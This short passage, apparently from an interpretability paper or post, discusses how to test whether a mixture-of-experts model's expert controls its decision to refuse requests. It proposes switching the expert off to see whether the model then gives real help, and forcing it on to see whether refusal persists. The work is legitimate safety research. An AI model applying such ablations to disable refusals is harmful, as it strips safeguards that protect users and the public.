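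Such a ranking supplies candidates, as a sparse autoencoder's top latents do. An expert may be active during refusals because it handles words such as "sorry", just as the fifty neurons that Liu, Li and Wu ablated affected the wording of refusals and not the decision to refuse. To test whether an expert controls the decision, researchers would have to turn it off and check whether the model gives real help with the request. They would then have to force it on for a few tokens of a harmless answer and check whether the model keeps refusing after the router selects experts normally again.
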